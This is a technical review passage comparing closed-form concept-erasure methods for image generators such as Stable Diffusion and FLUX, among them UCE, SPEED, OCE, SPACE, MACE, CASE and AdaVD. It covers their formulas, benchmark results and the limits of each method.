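Protecting concepts leaves less room for edits in an image generator than in a language model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768-dimensional text embeddings, so protecting 700 linearly independent concepts leaves 68 directions free. An embedding in a random direction would have about 9% of its squared length in those 68 directions, and erasing it exactly would take a weight change about 3.4 times as large as without the constraint. Real concepts resemble one another, so the change would usually have to be even larger.

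*SPEED* deals with this mainly by shortening the list. It keeps only the non-target concepts that an erasure would disturb most and adds variations of them, so that the covariance retains a usable null space. It also keeps the outputs unchanged for inputs that occur in every generation, such as the start-of-text token.

Zhang and colleagues published a closely related method, which they call double projections, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Besides projecting the erased concept onto safe ones to get its anchor, the method confines the change to the null space of the preserved embeddings. For one erased concept $c$ with anchor $c^*$, their update is

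$$\Delta = \frac{W_{old}(c^* - c)\,x^T}{\|x\|^2}\,U^T, \qquad x = U^Tc$$

Since $Ux = Pc$, this is the single-edit formula above with $r = W_{old}(c^* - c)$. It exists only if $x$ is not zero, so it cannot erase a concept that is a combination of protected ones. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from UCE's objective and mention AlphaEdit as related work on feed-forward layers. They did not test SPEED.

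They measured how often a classifier still recognised the erased class, and how far its accuracy fell on the other classes:

| Test | Unedited: erased class | UCE: erased class | Double projections: erased class | UCE: drop on others | Double projections: drop on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Five artists' styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
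| Ten objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

Most of the gap between UCE and double projections in erasing objects from Stable Diffusion comes from golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 56% of the images after UCE. Without golf balls, the averages would be 2.4% for UCE and 0.9% for double projections. The advantage on other classes is more even, though cassette players and churches account for much of it. Each method takes about seven seconds per edit of Stable Diffusion. On FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers, Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to layers that embed the text. Their text gives UCE's drop on FLUX as 23.9%, but in their table that number is UCE's accuracy on the erased classes.

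The drops are not zero, although protected embeddings should keep exactly the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which adds position information and then mixes the tokens of the prompt. The embedding of "church" in a real prompt therefore differs from the one in the preservation set. The constraint protects only the listed vectors and their linear combinations, so the output for any other part of the prompt's embedding can still change.

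### Rotating the outputs

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues against adding anything to the weights. In a small experiment, the researchers changed a generator's cross-attention matrices in three ways and prompted it for a cat. Halving all the weights barely changed the picture. Applying the same rotation to every column turned the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. The paper concludes that a concept depends on the directions of the columns, and general image quality on the angles between them. An additive update changes the columns' lengths, directions and angles at once. The evidence is thin, since it consists of example pictures for one concept.

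Their method, OCE, therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but preserves lengths and angles. With the preserved embeddings in $C_0$, the basic version solves

$$\min_{Q^TQ = I} \|QW_{old}C_E - W_{old}C_*\|^2 + \|QW_{old}C_0 - W_{old}C_0\|^2$$

The matrix $A$ holds the old outputs, first for the erased embeddings and then for the preserved ones, and $B$ holds the corresponding wanted outputs. The singular value decomposition of $BA^T$ is $U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The best $Q$ is $UV^T$, the 1966 solution to the Procrustes problem.

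In the toy memory with $(2,0)$ preserved, the best $Q$ turns every output clockwise by 14 degrees. The output for $(1,1)$ turns just over halfway to the direction of $(3,1)$, but its length stays at 1.41, while the target's length is 3.16. The preserved output moves from $(2,0)$ to $(1.94, -0.49)$, because the objective again only penalizes changes to it and doesn't forbid them.

Rotation also conflicts with rewriting an association, because it keeps the distance between any two outputs the same. If the anchor's output stays where it was, the erased concept's output ends up exactly as far from it as before. OCE can therefore move the erased concept away from its old output, but it generally cannot give it the anchor's. To erase many concepts at once, the researchers drop the one-to-one targets and push the space spanned by all the erased outputs away from directions outside the span of the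 anchors' outputs. They acknowledge that results may then fall between concepts, which makes the method less suitable for edits that need a precise replacement.

One part of OCE comes from language-model editing, although the paper credits earlier orthogonal methods to continual learning and fine-tuning. To protect general image quality, OCE averages $cc^T$ over the tokens of 30,000 COCO captions. ROME computed this key covariance from Wikipedia, and TIME replaced it with the identity matrix. The researchers tested that replacement while erasing 100 celebrities. A face detector still recognised the erased people in 6.7% of images with the identity matrix, compared with 3.4% with the covariance. FID on COCO prompts was 22.8 with the identity matrix and 18.3 with the covariance. Accuracy on other celebrities was nearly the same, at 94.3% and 94.4% respectively.

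The same paper tests UCE, SPEED and OCE side by side on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Celebrities erased | Measure | UCE | SPEED | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Erased people still recognised | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | Other people recognised | 90.9% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| 50 | Erased people still recognised | 38.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 50 | Other people recognised | 88.3% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| 100 | Erased people still recognised | 58.7% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
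| 100 | Other people recognised | 76.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |

The null-space constraint makes little difference when erasing 10 people but a very large difference when erasing 100, where UCE fails on both measures. For 100 people, SPEED took 5 seconds, not counting the time to prepare its preservation set, and OCE took 4.3 seconds. MACE, which trains small add-on modules, came close to SPEED's accuracy but took half an hour.

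The methods rank differently on single objects. Across five everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, the classifier still recognised the erased class in 21.8% of images after SPEED, 14.0% after UCE and 4.6% after OCE. All three left the other classes almost untouched. SPEED did worst on airplanes, which the classifier still recognised in 57.8% of images. One possible reason is that a concept with only a small component in the null space gets a weak edit, because the penalty $\alpha$ on the weights then outweighs the gain from erasing it.

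### Fewer weights

*Empty SPACE* starts from a different problem. On Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value projections have 340 million weights against 19 million in version 1.5, UCE and SPEED often fail to erase the target. The paper suggests that information about a concept is spread too thinly over such large matrices, and that concentrating it in fewer weights would make it easier to remove. Its method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective $\mathcal{L}(W)$:

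$$\min_W \mathcal{L}(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

No single formula solves this, because the absolute value has no derivative at zero. SPACE takes a gradient step on UCE's objective, then moves every weight a fixed amount towards zero, stopping at zero. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, which takes under two minutes. This leaves 80% to 90% of the weights at zero and cuts storage for the edited matrices by about 70%.

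This explanation is hard to reconcile with UCE's algebra. A UCE edit amounts to multiplying the text embeddings by a matrix that doesn't depend on $W_{old}$, so adding rows to $W_{old}$ cannot weaken that step. The added penalty also applies to the weights themselves rather than to their change, so SPACE would alter the model even if there were no concepts to erase.

The results for styles show the cost. The paper reports how often CLIP recognised each style after the researchers erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL:

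| Style | Unedited | UCE | SPEED | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 92% | 72% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% |
| Andy Warhol | 98% | 96% | 96% | 74% |

SPACE erased Van Gogh more than the other two did, but it damaged Picasso even more than Van Gogh. The paper nevertheless calls this the best trade-off between erasure and preservation.

The evidence for SPACE is stronger on nudity, where broad suppression may be acceptable. On the I2P prompts, 21.1% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 still contained nudity after SPACE, against 39.4% for UCE and 47.9% for SPEED. Stronger sparsity reduced SPACE's figure to 2.8%. When the researchers ran the same iterations without the sparsity penalty, Van Gogh's style survived on Stable Diffusion XL, so the erasure comes from the penalty rather than the repetition.

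Such figures can't be compared directly across papers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the OCE paper found nudity on the same benchmark in 24% of images after UCE and 20% after SPEED, the reverse of their order in the SPACE paper. The two papers tested different versions of the model, and the rate before erasure was 52% in the OCE paper and 67% in the SPACE paper.

### The covariance comes back during generation

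Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, change the attention values while the model generates an image and leave the weights unchanged. They build on AdaVD, an earlier method that records the attention value $t$ of the erased concept and removes the component along $t$ from every other attention value $v$. But $t$ also contains features the concept shares with others, so removing Bruce Lee's attention value in full also removes some features common to all faces.

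Their method, CARE, records the attention values of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ kept concepts, it replaces $t$ with a new direction:

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}t, \qquad v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d^Tv}{d^Td}\,d$$

Like Perfusion's gate, the factor $\delta$ stays near zero unless $v$ resembles $t$. The direction $d$ has the same form as ROME's $C^{-1}k_*$ but is computed from the layer's outputs instead of its inputs. Upman and colleagues trace it to Fisher's linear discriminant, a 1936 method for separating two groups of data. They cite AlphaEdit for constrained editing but do not cite ROME, so they seem to have reached ROME's direction independently.

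They also prove that, as $\gamma$ goes to zero, $d$ becomes the projection of $t$ onto the null space of the kept values, and attention values in the span of the kept ones stay exactly the same. A very large $\gamma$ recovers AdaVD, so in principle $\gamma$ moves the method smoothly between full erasure and full protection.

In practice, too much protection (a small $\gamma$) prevents the erasure. With $\gamma = 0.1$, images for Bruce Lee prompts still had a CLIP score of 30.0, about the same as the unedited model's 30.8. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the score dropped abruptly to 17.2. The toy example shows why a small $\gamma$ fails. If $t = (1,1)$ and the kept value is $(2,0)$, the limiting direction is $(0,1)$, and removing it from $t$ leaves $(1,0)$, the part that the erased concept shares with the kept one. ROME's scaling would instead subtract $t\,(d^Tv)/(d^Tt)$, which removes all of $t$ and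 leaves the kept value unchanged, but disturbs some other values more.

Upman and colleagues compare CARE mainly with AdaVD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none of their tables includes UCE or SPEED. When they erased Bruce Lee, CARE lowered his CLIP score to 18.4, against 20.7 for AdaVD, and changed pictures of Tom Cruise less, with an FID of 5.9 against 13.1. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE preserved other characters better than AdaVD but erased Mickey less thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 22.6 against 19.9. CARE adds 1.2 seconds of preparation and 0.7% to the time per image. Anyone with a copy of the model can leave CARE out, as they could a filter.

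FID may not measure preservation well here. After CARE erased Snoopy, the FID for SpongeBob was 7.4, slightly better than AdaVD's 8.6. But SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while under AdaVD it stayed at 27.3. A drop that large suggests that the pictures matched their prompts less well. The paper treats the CLIP score as secondary and doesn't discuss it.

The choice of concepts to keep also matters. When Bruce Lee was erased, keeping concepts closely related to him gave a CLIP score of 22.9 for him and an FID of 10.0 for Tom Cruise. Keeping a set chosen to be separate from him gave 17.2 and 6.5, which are better on both measures. In the null-space formula, the edit cannot use directions spanned by the kept concepts, and close relatives span the directions that distinguish the target from other concepts.

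## What is looked up: why a text embedding is not a subject key

ROME and UCE both take their memory key from the last token of a name, but at different stages of a model's computation. ROME's key averages the feed-forward activations at a token picked out by causal tracing over several random prefixes. UCE's key is the text embedding of a short name's last token, and no experiment had shown that this token affects the picture more than the others in the prompt.

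The effect of an edit depends on whether it comes before or after the tokens exchange information. Causal tracing suggests that GPT-2 XL copies a fact from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt mainly in its later layers. ROME edits a block below those layers, so they copy the new fact. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder has finished mixing the tokens before $W_K$ and $W_V$ receive them. Other positions in the prompt already contain part of the concept, so changing the output for the concept's name does not remove it from those positions.

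### How a concept spreads over a prompt

Because CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, a name affects the embeddings of everything after it, including later words, the end-of-text marker and the padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) points out that language models usually mask the padding so that it has no effect, but text-to-image models can use it like any other token. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's encoder has no padding mask, so its padding embeddings contain information from the prompt. If a prompt takes up ten of the 77 positions, the other 67 can all contain some information about the concept.

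Such traces can be enough for the model to draw the concept. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. By contrast, *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that blocking the embeddings of the prompt's words changed the picture substantially, while blocking the same number of padding embeddings had a negligible effect. Both results make sense if the later positions hold a redundant copy of the concept. The copy makes little difference while the word is present, but it may be enough to bring the concept back once an edit has removed the word's contribution.

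Linearity gives UCE some protection against this. The overlap that makes an erasure disturb similar protected concepts also carries part of the erasure to padding embeddings that contain some of the name. But the outputs for all these embeddings shift in the same direction, from the name's output towards the output for "art". A padding embedding's output should instead shift by the difference between padding after the artist's name and padding after "art", which can be quite a different vector.

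### MACE: new targets for the words around the name

MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure, starts with a least-squares solve that gives each surrounding word its own target. Take a prompt that contains the phrase to erase, and a second prompt in which a broader or generic concept replaces that phrase. Let $e_i^f$ be the embedding of a surrounding word in the first prompt and $e_i^g$ the embedding of the same word in the second. With embeddings $e_j^p$ to preserve, the new key projection minimises

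$$\sum_i \|W'_Ke_i^f - W_Ke_i^g\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j \|W'_Ke_j^p - W_Ke_j^p\|^2$$

and the same formula applies to $W_V$. When the erased phrase is "airplane" and the generic concept is "sky", a word that follows "airplane" gets the attention key that it would have after "sky".

Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting $W_K$ gives the update

$$\Delta = W_K\sum_i (e_i^g - e_i^f)(e_i^f)^T\Big(\sum_i e_i^f(e_i^f)^T + \lambda_1\sum_j e_j^p(e_j^p)^T\Big)^{-1}$$

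This is MEMIT's update with a key covariance that Lu and colleagues compute from image captions, by default those in COCO. MACE therefore restored the covariance that TIME had replaced with the identity matrix. Users can also add related concepts to preserve, with a separate weight. As in TIME, the terms for words before the erased phrase only preserve the matrix's old outputs.

The three closed-form edits of cross-attention choose different tokens:

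| Edit | Tokens that get a target | Target |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | Every token of the source prompt, and the padding | The same token in the destination prompt |
| UCE | The last token of the concept's name | The last token of the anchor's name |
| MACE, closed-form step | The words around the name | The same words around a generic concept |

MACE leaves the concept's name out of this step to avoid harming other concepts that share words with it, and handles the name by fine-tuning. For each concept, the original model generates eight images, and a segmentation tool marks where the object appears. Gradient descent then trains a low-rank addition to $W_K$ and $W_V$ for 50 steps, so that the name's tokens receive less attention in the marked regions.

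With 100 concepts there are 100 such additions, and averaging them makes them interfere. Lu and colleagues instead merge them with a second least-squares solve, which fits a single matrix to reproduce each addition's outputs for its own concept and the old outputs for the preserved embeddings. Kumari and colleagues used a similar merge for personalised models, but with an exact constraint instead of a penalty.

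### What the closed-form step does on its own

Lu and colleagues tested the parts of MACE by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counting how often a face detector still recognised them. They also tested 100 others that the edit was supposed to preserve. The last column is the harmonic mean of the share of erased celebrities that the detector no longer recognised and the share of preserved ones that it still recognised.

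| Version | Erased people recognised | Other people recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% | 6.8 |
| Closed-form step only | 67.8% | 85.1% | 46.7 |
| Step and fine-tuned additions, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% | 48.7 |
| Step and fine-tuned additions, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% | 70.2 |
| Full method | 4.3% | 84.6% | 89.8 |

The step alone lowers recognition of the erased people by 29 points, although it sets no new target for their names. Because the matrix is linear, changing the outputs for the surrounding words also changes the output for the name wherever their embeddings overlap, so the drop doesn't measure how much of a celebrity's likeness comes from those words. The table has no version without the step, so it doesn't show how much the step adds to the full method.

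The last row and the one above it use different denoising steps for fine-tuning. Early in denoising, the picture is only a vague face that could become anyone, so training on those steps can damage the model's images of everyone who shares a first name with an erased person. The full method trains mostly on later steps, when the identity is already clear. In the paper's example, the model should still draw Bill Murray after Bill Clinton is erased.

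The paper also reports erasing 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities. UCE preserved the other celebrities much less well once it erased more than ten. With only 100 people protected, its FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions also went outside a reasonable range. MACE's overall score also fell between 10 and 100 celebrities, and Lu and colleagues mention this as a possible obstacle to erasing thousands.

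For 100 artists' styles, the measure is the CLIP score between the picture and a prompt that names the artist:

| Method | Erased artists | Other artists | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.6 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| UCE | 21.3 | 25.7 | 77.7 |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 12.7 |

UCE removed the styles slightly more thoroughly but badly degraded ordinary pictures. Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of only 15.1 after erasing the same number of artists while protecting 900 others. The retention group here has only 100 artists, which probably explains much of the difference.

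Synonyms test more directly whether an edit removes a concept or only a word. Lu and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, one at a time, and prompted each edited model with three synonyms, such as "car", "vehicle" and "motorcar" for "automobile". After UCE erased "automobile", CLIP recognised the class in 4.7% of images prompted with that word and 37.3% of those prompted with synonyms. After MACE, the rates were 7.0% and 14.2%. Across all ten classes, CLIP recognised the erased class in 13.5% of images for the class name and 23.2% for synonyms after UCE, compared with 8.5% and 10.5% after MACE. MACE therefore depends less on the exact word, although its fine-tuning and its more varied training prompts, which GPT-4 wrote, may contribute as much as the closed-form step.

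### Looking at the picture instead of the prompt

A description can also evoke a concept without using its name or any synonym. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, argue that edits based on text embeddings miss such prompts. Their method identifies a concept by the cross-attention layers' outputs while the model generates it. They first called the method PURE, then renamed it CASE in a revised paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (2026).

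They first tested how well each representation recognises a concept in new prompts. For each concept, they wrote six short prompts from templates such as "a photo of Pikachu" and computed the main directions of variation separately for the text embeddings and the cross-attention outputs. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the concept from nine others of the same kind and tested it on longer, more natural prompts. With six vectors per concept, the classifier recognised 12.0% of the new prompts using text embeddings and 64.3% using cross-attention outputs. Raising the number of cross-attention vectors to 600 increased the figure only to 65.8%.

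The result is striking but has two weaknesses. The score measures only recall, not how often each classifier wrongly accepted prompts about other concepts. Also, at least one of the natural prompts on the project page contains the name: "Pikachu runs up a mountain with the sun setting behind it." CLIP computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it, so the embedding of "Pikachu" at the start of this prompt is identical to its embedding in a prompt that consists of the name alone. If the text classifier missed prompts like this, it must have relied on some other vector, such as a summary of the whole prompt. The test may therefore be better evidence about such summaries than about the name tokens that UCE edits.

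To build the edit, Moon and colleagues run Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each template prompt from ten random starting images, with ten denoising steps each. At every cross-attention layer they average the output over the image, which gives 600 vectors per layer for the concept to erase. They do the same for the nine concepts to keep. The main directions of the two sets of vectors define two projections, $P_F$ onto the space to forget and $P_R$ onto the space to retain.

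Subtracting $P_F$ from the identity matrix would remove the concept but also damage anything it shares with the retained ones. CASE therefore uses the matrix closest to $I - P_F$ that leaves every vector in the retained space unchanged:

$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R), \qquad W'_K = EW_K, \qquad W'_V = EW_V$$

Under this constraint, if the space to forget is a single direction $f$ of length one, then $Ef = \cos^2\theta\, f$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and the retained space. At 45 degrees, half of the concept's vector remains. A concept that closely resembles the retained ones is therefore hard to erase. The null-space methods have the same difficulty, but they would need larger weights, whereas here the edit becomes weaker.

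The form of CASE's edit comes from *CURE* (2025), which builds its projection from text embeddings and applies it to the same weights in about 22 seconds. The change of representation moves the projection to the other side of the matrix. UCE's edited matrix, $W_{old}M$, changes the text embeddings before they enter the layer, while CASE's, $EW_{old}$, changes the layer's output. CASE's edit has no memory key or value, so it filters the layer's output rather than editing an association.

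This argument fits the value projection well. The layer's output is a weighted average of attention values, so if the attention weights stayed the same, multiplying $W_V$ by $E$ would filter the output exactly. The argument doesn't explain why the same $E$ should apply to $W_K$, because attention keys serve a different purpose and may not share directions with attention values.

### How well the filter works

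Moon and colleagues erased ten concepts, one at a time, and tested each edited model on 10,000 varied prompts about the erased concept. Automatic detectors counted how often the concept still appeared and how often the model still drew related concepts correctly. Nudity has no obvious related concepts, so the researchers used concepts with nearby text embeddings for the second measure.

| Concepts | Measure | Unedited | UCE | CURE | CASE |
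|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three artists' styles | Erased concept detected | 65.5% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 20.7% |
| | Other concepts detected | 63.6% | 14.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| Three cartoon characters | Erased concept detected | 85.5% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| | Other concepts detected | 66.3% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Three celebrities | Erased concept detected | 68.5% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| | Other concepts detected | 62.1% | 47.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
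| Nudity | Erased concept detected | 37.7% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| | Other concepts detected | 60.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 40.2% |

CASE has the best balance in every group. The table also weakens the claim that edits based on text embeddings miss varied prompts. UCE uses only text embeddings, yet it erased characters and celebrities more thoroughly than CASE on the same prompts. It also damaged other characters and people, however. UCE left the concept in many pictures only for styles and nudity.

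An ablation gives better evidence for the change of representation because it keeps the rest of the method similar. Detectors still found the erased concept in 39.2% of pictures with directions from the text encoder, compared with 13.9% with directions from cross-attention outputs. Both versions preserved about 61% of other concepts. The denoising run also matters, since the concept remained in 74.1% of pictures when Moon and colleagues used one step instead of ten.

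Deliberate attacks are a harder test because they search for wording or embeddings that bring the concept back. One such attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, recovered nudity in 99.2% of attempts against UCE and 34.7% against CASE. Another, which learns a new text embedding for the erased concept, succeeded in 51.4% of attempts against UCE and 23.2% against CASE. Filtering the output blocks more of these attacks than editing one input does, but not all of them.

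CASE also needs a list of concepts to keep. Without one, it removes Pikachu almost completely but badly damages related characters. When Moon and colleagues erased 100 styles without such a list, the CLIP score for other styles was 19.6, down from 25.1 after erasing one style. Other styles scored 3.3 points higher than erased styles with CASE, and 1.5 points higher with MACE. The MACE paper reports a gap of 6.0 for MACE, and a score of 28.6 for other artists, compared with 15.4 in Moon and colleagues' test. The two papers nominally follow the same protocol, so MACE must have been run or scored differently in each, and the size of CASE's advantage is uncertain.

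### How much room the keys have

The text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 1 have 768 dimensions, while the memory keys in ROME and MEMIT have 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. With more dimensions, more of a new key lies outside the span of the preserved keys. If an edit must preserve 500 random keys exactly, a new random key has on average 35% of its squared length outside their span in Stable Diffusion, 92% in GPT-2 XL and 97% in GPT-J. Real keys are not random, and related concepts have similar embeddings, so less of a new key lies outside the span in all three models. Image generators have even less room for edits because a concept spreads over the prompt, so each erased concept adds keys for the surrounding words and the padding as well as its own. This is one reason UCE breaks down after a few hundred artists while MEMIT can write thousands of facts, although MEMIT also spreads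 its edits over several layers.

### Fixed and changing text states

Editing $W_K$ or $W_V$ does not change the text embeddings these matrices take as input, so the edits for the 16 layers can be solved independently, whereas MEMIT has to run the model again after each layer it edits.

The updates can be solved independently, but their effects interact, because an edit in one cross-attention layer changes the image features that supply the queries in the next. Methods that use text embeddings can ignore this when they compute the update, because the queries don't appear in their objective.

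CASE lacks that advantage because its vectors depend on the image, and therefore on the earlier layers. It collects them from the unedited model and then edits all the layers at once, so the upper layers of the edited model work with outputs that differ from the measured ones. Moon and colleagues' results suggest that this mismatch is tolerable when erasing one concept.

### Joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no U-Net and no separate cross-attention layers. Text tokens and image tokens go through the same attention layers, and the blocks of layers update both. (Stable Diffusion 3 uses separate weights for the two kinds of token, while FLUX does so only in its early blocks and then uses one set of weights for both.) If $c_i^l$ is the vector for text token $i$ entering block $l$, and $x^l$ stands for the image tokens at denoising step $t$, then

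$$c_i^{l+1} = c_i^l + g^l(c_1^l, \dots, c_n^l,\, x^l,\, t)$$

Here $g^l$ is what the block adds. The text vector that reaches the tenth block therefore depends on the image, the denoising step and any edit to the first nine. *Padding Tone* found a sign of this in both models. Padding tokens carry meaningful information during denoising even if the text encoder put none there, and they seem to act as registers, where the network stores information for later use.

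This removes the property that made TIME and UCE simple. The embedding of a name is now the memory key only at the network's input. Solving for a later block would require the vectors that arrive there, which vary from image to image. One could follow MEMIT and edit the blocks in order, collecting new keys after each edit, but would also have to average over images and denoising steps.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by editing FLUX before the joint blocks, in the embedding layers of its text encoders. This also removes the interference from position information that had prevented exact preservation in Stable Diffusion. After UCE, the classifier no longer recognised five of the ten object classes there, but it still recognised churches in 63% of pictures, gas pumps in 73% and golf balls in 76%. With double projections, the highest figure was 12%, for churches. Editing this early changes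 the name before the encoder spreads it over the other tokens, much as ROME changes a fact before later layers copy it. ReFACT, which edits a block inside CLIP, shares this advantage over TIME.

Moon and colleagues tested their method on FLUX and Stable Diffusion XL by erasing cartoon characters, without a list of concepts to keep. Removing directions found in the text encoder hardly reduced these characters in either model over much of the range of settings they tried. Removing directions found in the attention outputs erased the characters far more in FLUX, and in Stable Diffusion XL the erasure became stronger as the method removed more directions. Related characters survived fairly well in both models.

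Changing text states would explain why the text directions fail in FLUX, where the later blocks no longer receive the encoder's embeddings, but not why they fail in Stable Diffusion XL, which still has a U-Net with fixed embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' successful text-based edits of FLUX also show that the encoder's representation of a concept can be good enough if the edit acts on it early. The two FLUX experiments differ in their concepts and formulas as well as in the layers they edit, so a direct comparison would require applying one method to both sets of layers.

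## What is retrieved: attention weights, image features and where the picture is stored

ROME's new memory value goes straight into the running state, but a cross-attention layer uses the outputs of its edited matrices less directly. The attention keys affect only the weights, which a softmax computes across all the tokens, and the attention values enter the image in proportion to those weights.

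### One softmax for all the tokens

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, "Monet" and "bridge". For simplicity, let $d = 1$, so that queries and attention keys are single numbers, and let the query at one image position and both attention keys equal 1. Both tokens then get the same score, so each has a weight of 0.5. Let the attention value be $(2, 0)$ for "Monet" and $(0, 2)$ for "bridge", where the first number represents the style and the second the object. The layer's output at that position is the weighted average of the two values, $(1, 1)$.

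An edit could weaken the style either by changing the attention key for "Monet" from 1 to −1 or by shrinking the attention value for "Monet" to $(0.48, 0)$.

| | Weight of "Monet" | Weight of "bridge" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.50 | 0.50 | (1, 1) |
| Attention key changed | 0.12 | 0.88 | (0.24, 1.76) |
| Attention value changed | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.24, 1) |
| Both changed | 0.12 | 0.88 | (0.06, 1.76) |

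Both edits reduce the style to 0.24. But changing the attention key for "Monet" also makes the bridge 76% stronger, although the bridge's own key and value are unchanged.

The ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on their own scores, so when one token's weight falls from $a$ to $a'$, all the other weights grow by the same factor, $(1 - a')/(1 - a)$, which is $0.88/0.5$ here. The effect is smaller where the edited token had little weight. At a position where the artist's name had a weight of 0.1, reducing that weight to zero would raise every other weight by 11%. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the softmax covers text and image tokens together, so some of the lost weight would go to other parts of the image.

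The closed-form edits don't take any of this into account, because they minimise the squared error in the attention keys and never use the queries. When UCE erases a single concept $c$ with residual $r$, the attention key of every token $j$ moves along the same vector $r$, by the amount $c^TA^{-1}c_j$. The token's score at image position $p$ therefore changes by

$$\frac{q_p \cdot r}{\sqrt{d}}\;\big(c^TA^{-1}c_j\big)$$

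If the second factor were the same for every token, all the scores would shift by the same amount and the attention weights would not change, however large the edit. A small error in an attention key can do more harm in a direction that many queries use than a large error orthogonal to those queries, which may do none. The solve does not distinguish between these directions.

Changing an attention value has a simpler effect. If an edit changes the attention value of token $i$ by $r$, the output at position $p$ changes by $a_{p,i}\,r$, so the change is largest where the token already has the most weight.

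Stable Diffusion then amplifies the influence of the text. At each denoising step it predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. It combines the two predictions by classifier-free guidance, which Kim and Qi write as

$$\tilde\Phi(z, c) = \Phi(z, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(z, c) - \Phi(z, \varnothing)\big)$$

If an edit changes only the prediction for the prompt, guidance multiplies that change by the scale $\alpha$, typically 7.5, whereas an equal change to the predictions for the prompt and the empty prompt is not amplified. Both predictions can change because the empty prompt also goes through the edited $W_K$ and $W_V$.

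### Attention keys or attention values?

Most closed-form methods edit both the key and value projection matrices. TIME's ablation and Perfusion's locked attention keys suggested that the attention values determine most of what is drawn.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, generated a cat and a dog in FLUX and exchanged either the attention keys or the attention values between the two runs. Exchanging the values turned each animal into the other, while exchanging the keys changed little. The evidence consists of example pictures, and a cat and a dog have much the same shape and position, so keys from one may work quite well for the other. Two concepts with different layouts would be a harder test, since Perfusion's locked keys affected the outline of an object.

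AdaVD, the method that Upman and colleagues built on, changes only attention values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, took the division between "where" and "what" from Tewel and colleagues and did not test it themselves, but their results are some of the best evidence for it. They compute the attention value $t$ of the last token in the concept's name. During generation, they replace the attention value $v$ of each token except the start marker by

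$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{t^Tv}{t^Tt}\,t, \qquad \delta = \frac{s}{1 + \exp\!\big(-p\,(\cos(t, v) - \epsilon)\big)}$$

With $\delta = 1$, this removes exactly the component of $v$ along $t$. Wang and colleagues set $s = 2$, $p = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.93$ for objects, styles and celebrities. An attention value with a cosine of 0.93 to $t$ then has $\delta = 1$, and one with a cosine of 0.90 has $\delta = 0.09$. If the value equals $t$, $\delta$ is close to 2 and $v'$ is close to $-t$, so the method reverses the concept's attention value instead of setting it to zero. Mickey Mouse has a cosine of about 0.65 to Snoopy, so an edit that erases Snoopy hardly affects Mickey.

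Wang and colleagues used AdaVD to erase Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.5 to 20.3, compared with 20.8 for MACE. The FID for Mickey, measured against the unedited model's pictures, was 5.7 with AdaVD and 118.0 with MACE. Much of this advantage comes from the gate $\delta$, which is almost zero for unrelated prompts, so the generator runs nearly unchanged. AdaVD's better preservation than methods that edit the weights is therefore only weak evidence that attention values are a better place to edit than attention keys.

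Wang and colleagues visualised the removed component, $v - v'$, separately. For prompts about Mickey, Van Gogh or Bruce Lee, it showed the erased character, style or person, and for unrelated prompts it showed no recognisable pattern. Since $v - v'$ is always a multiple of $t$, the attention value of a single token is enough to retrieve the concept.

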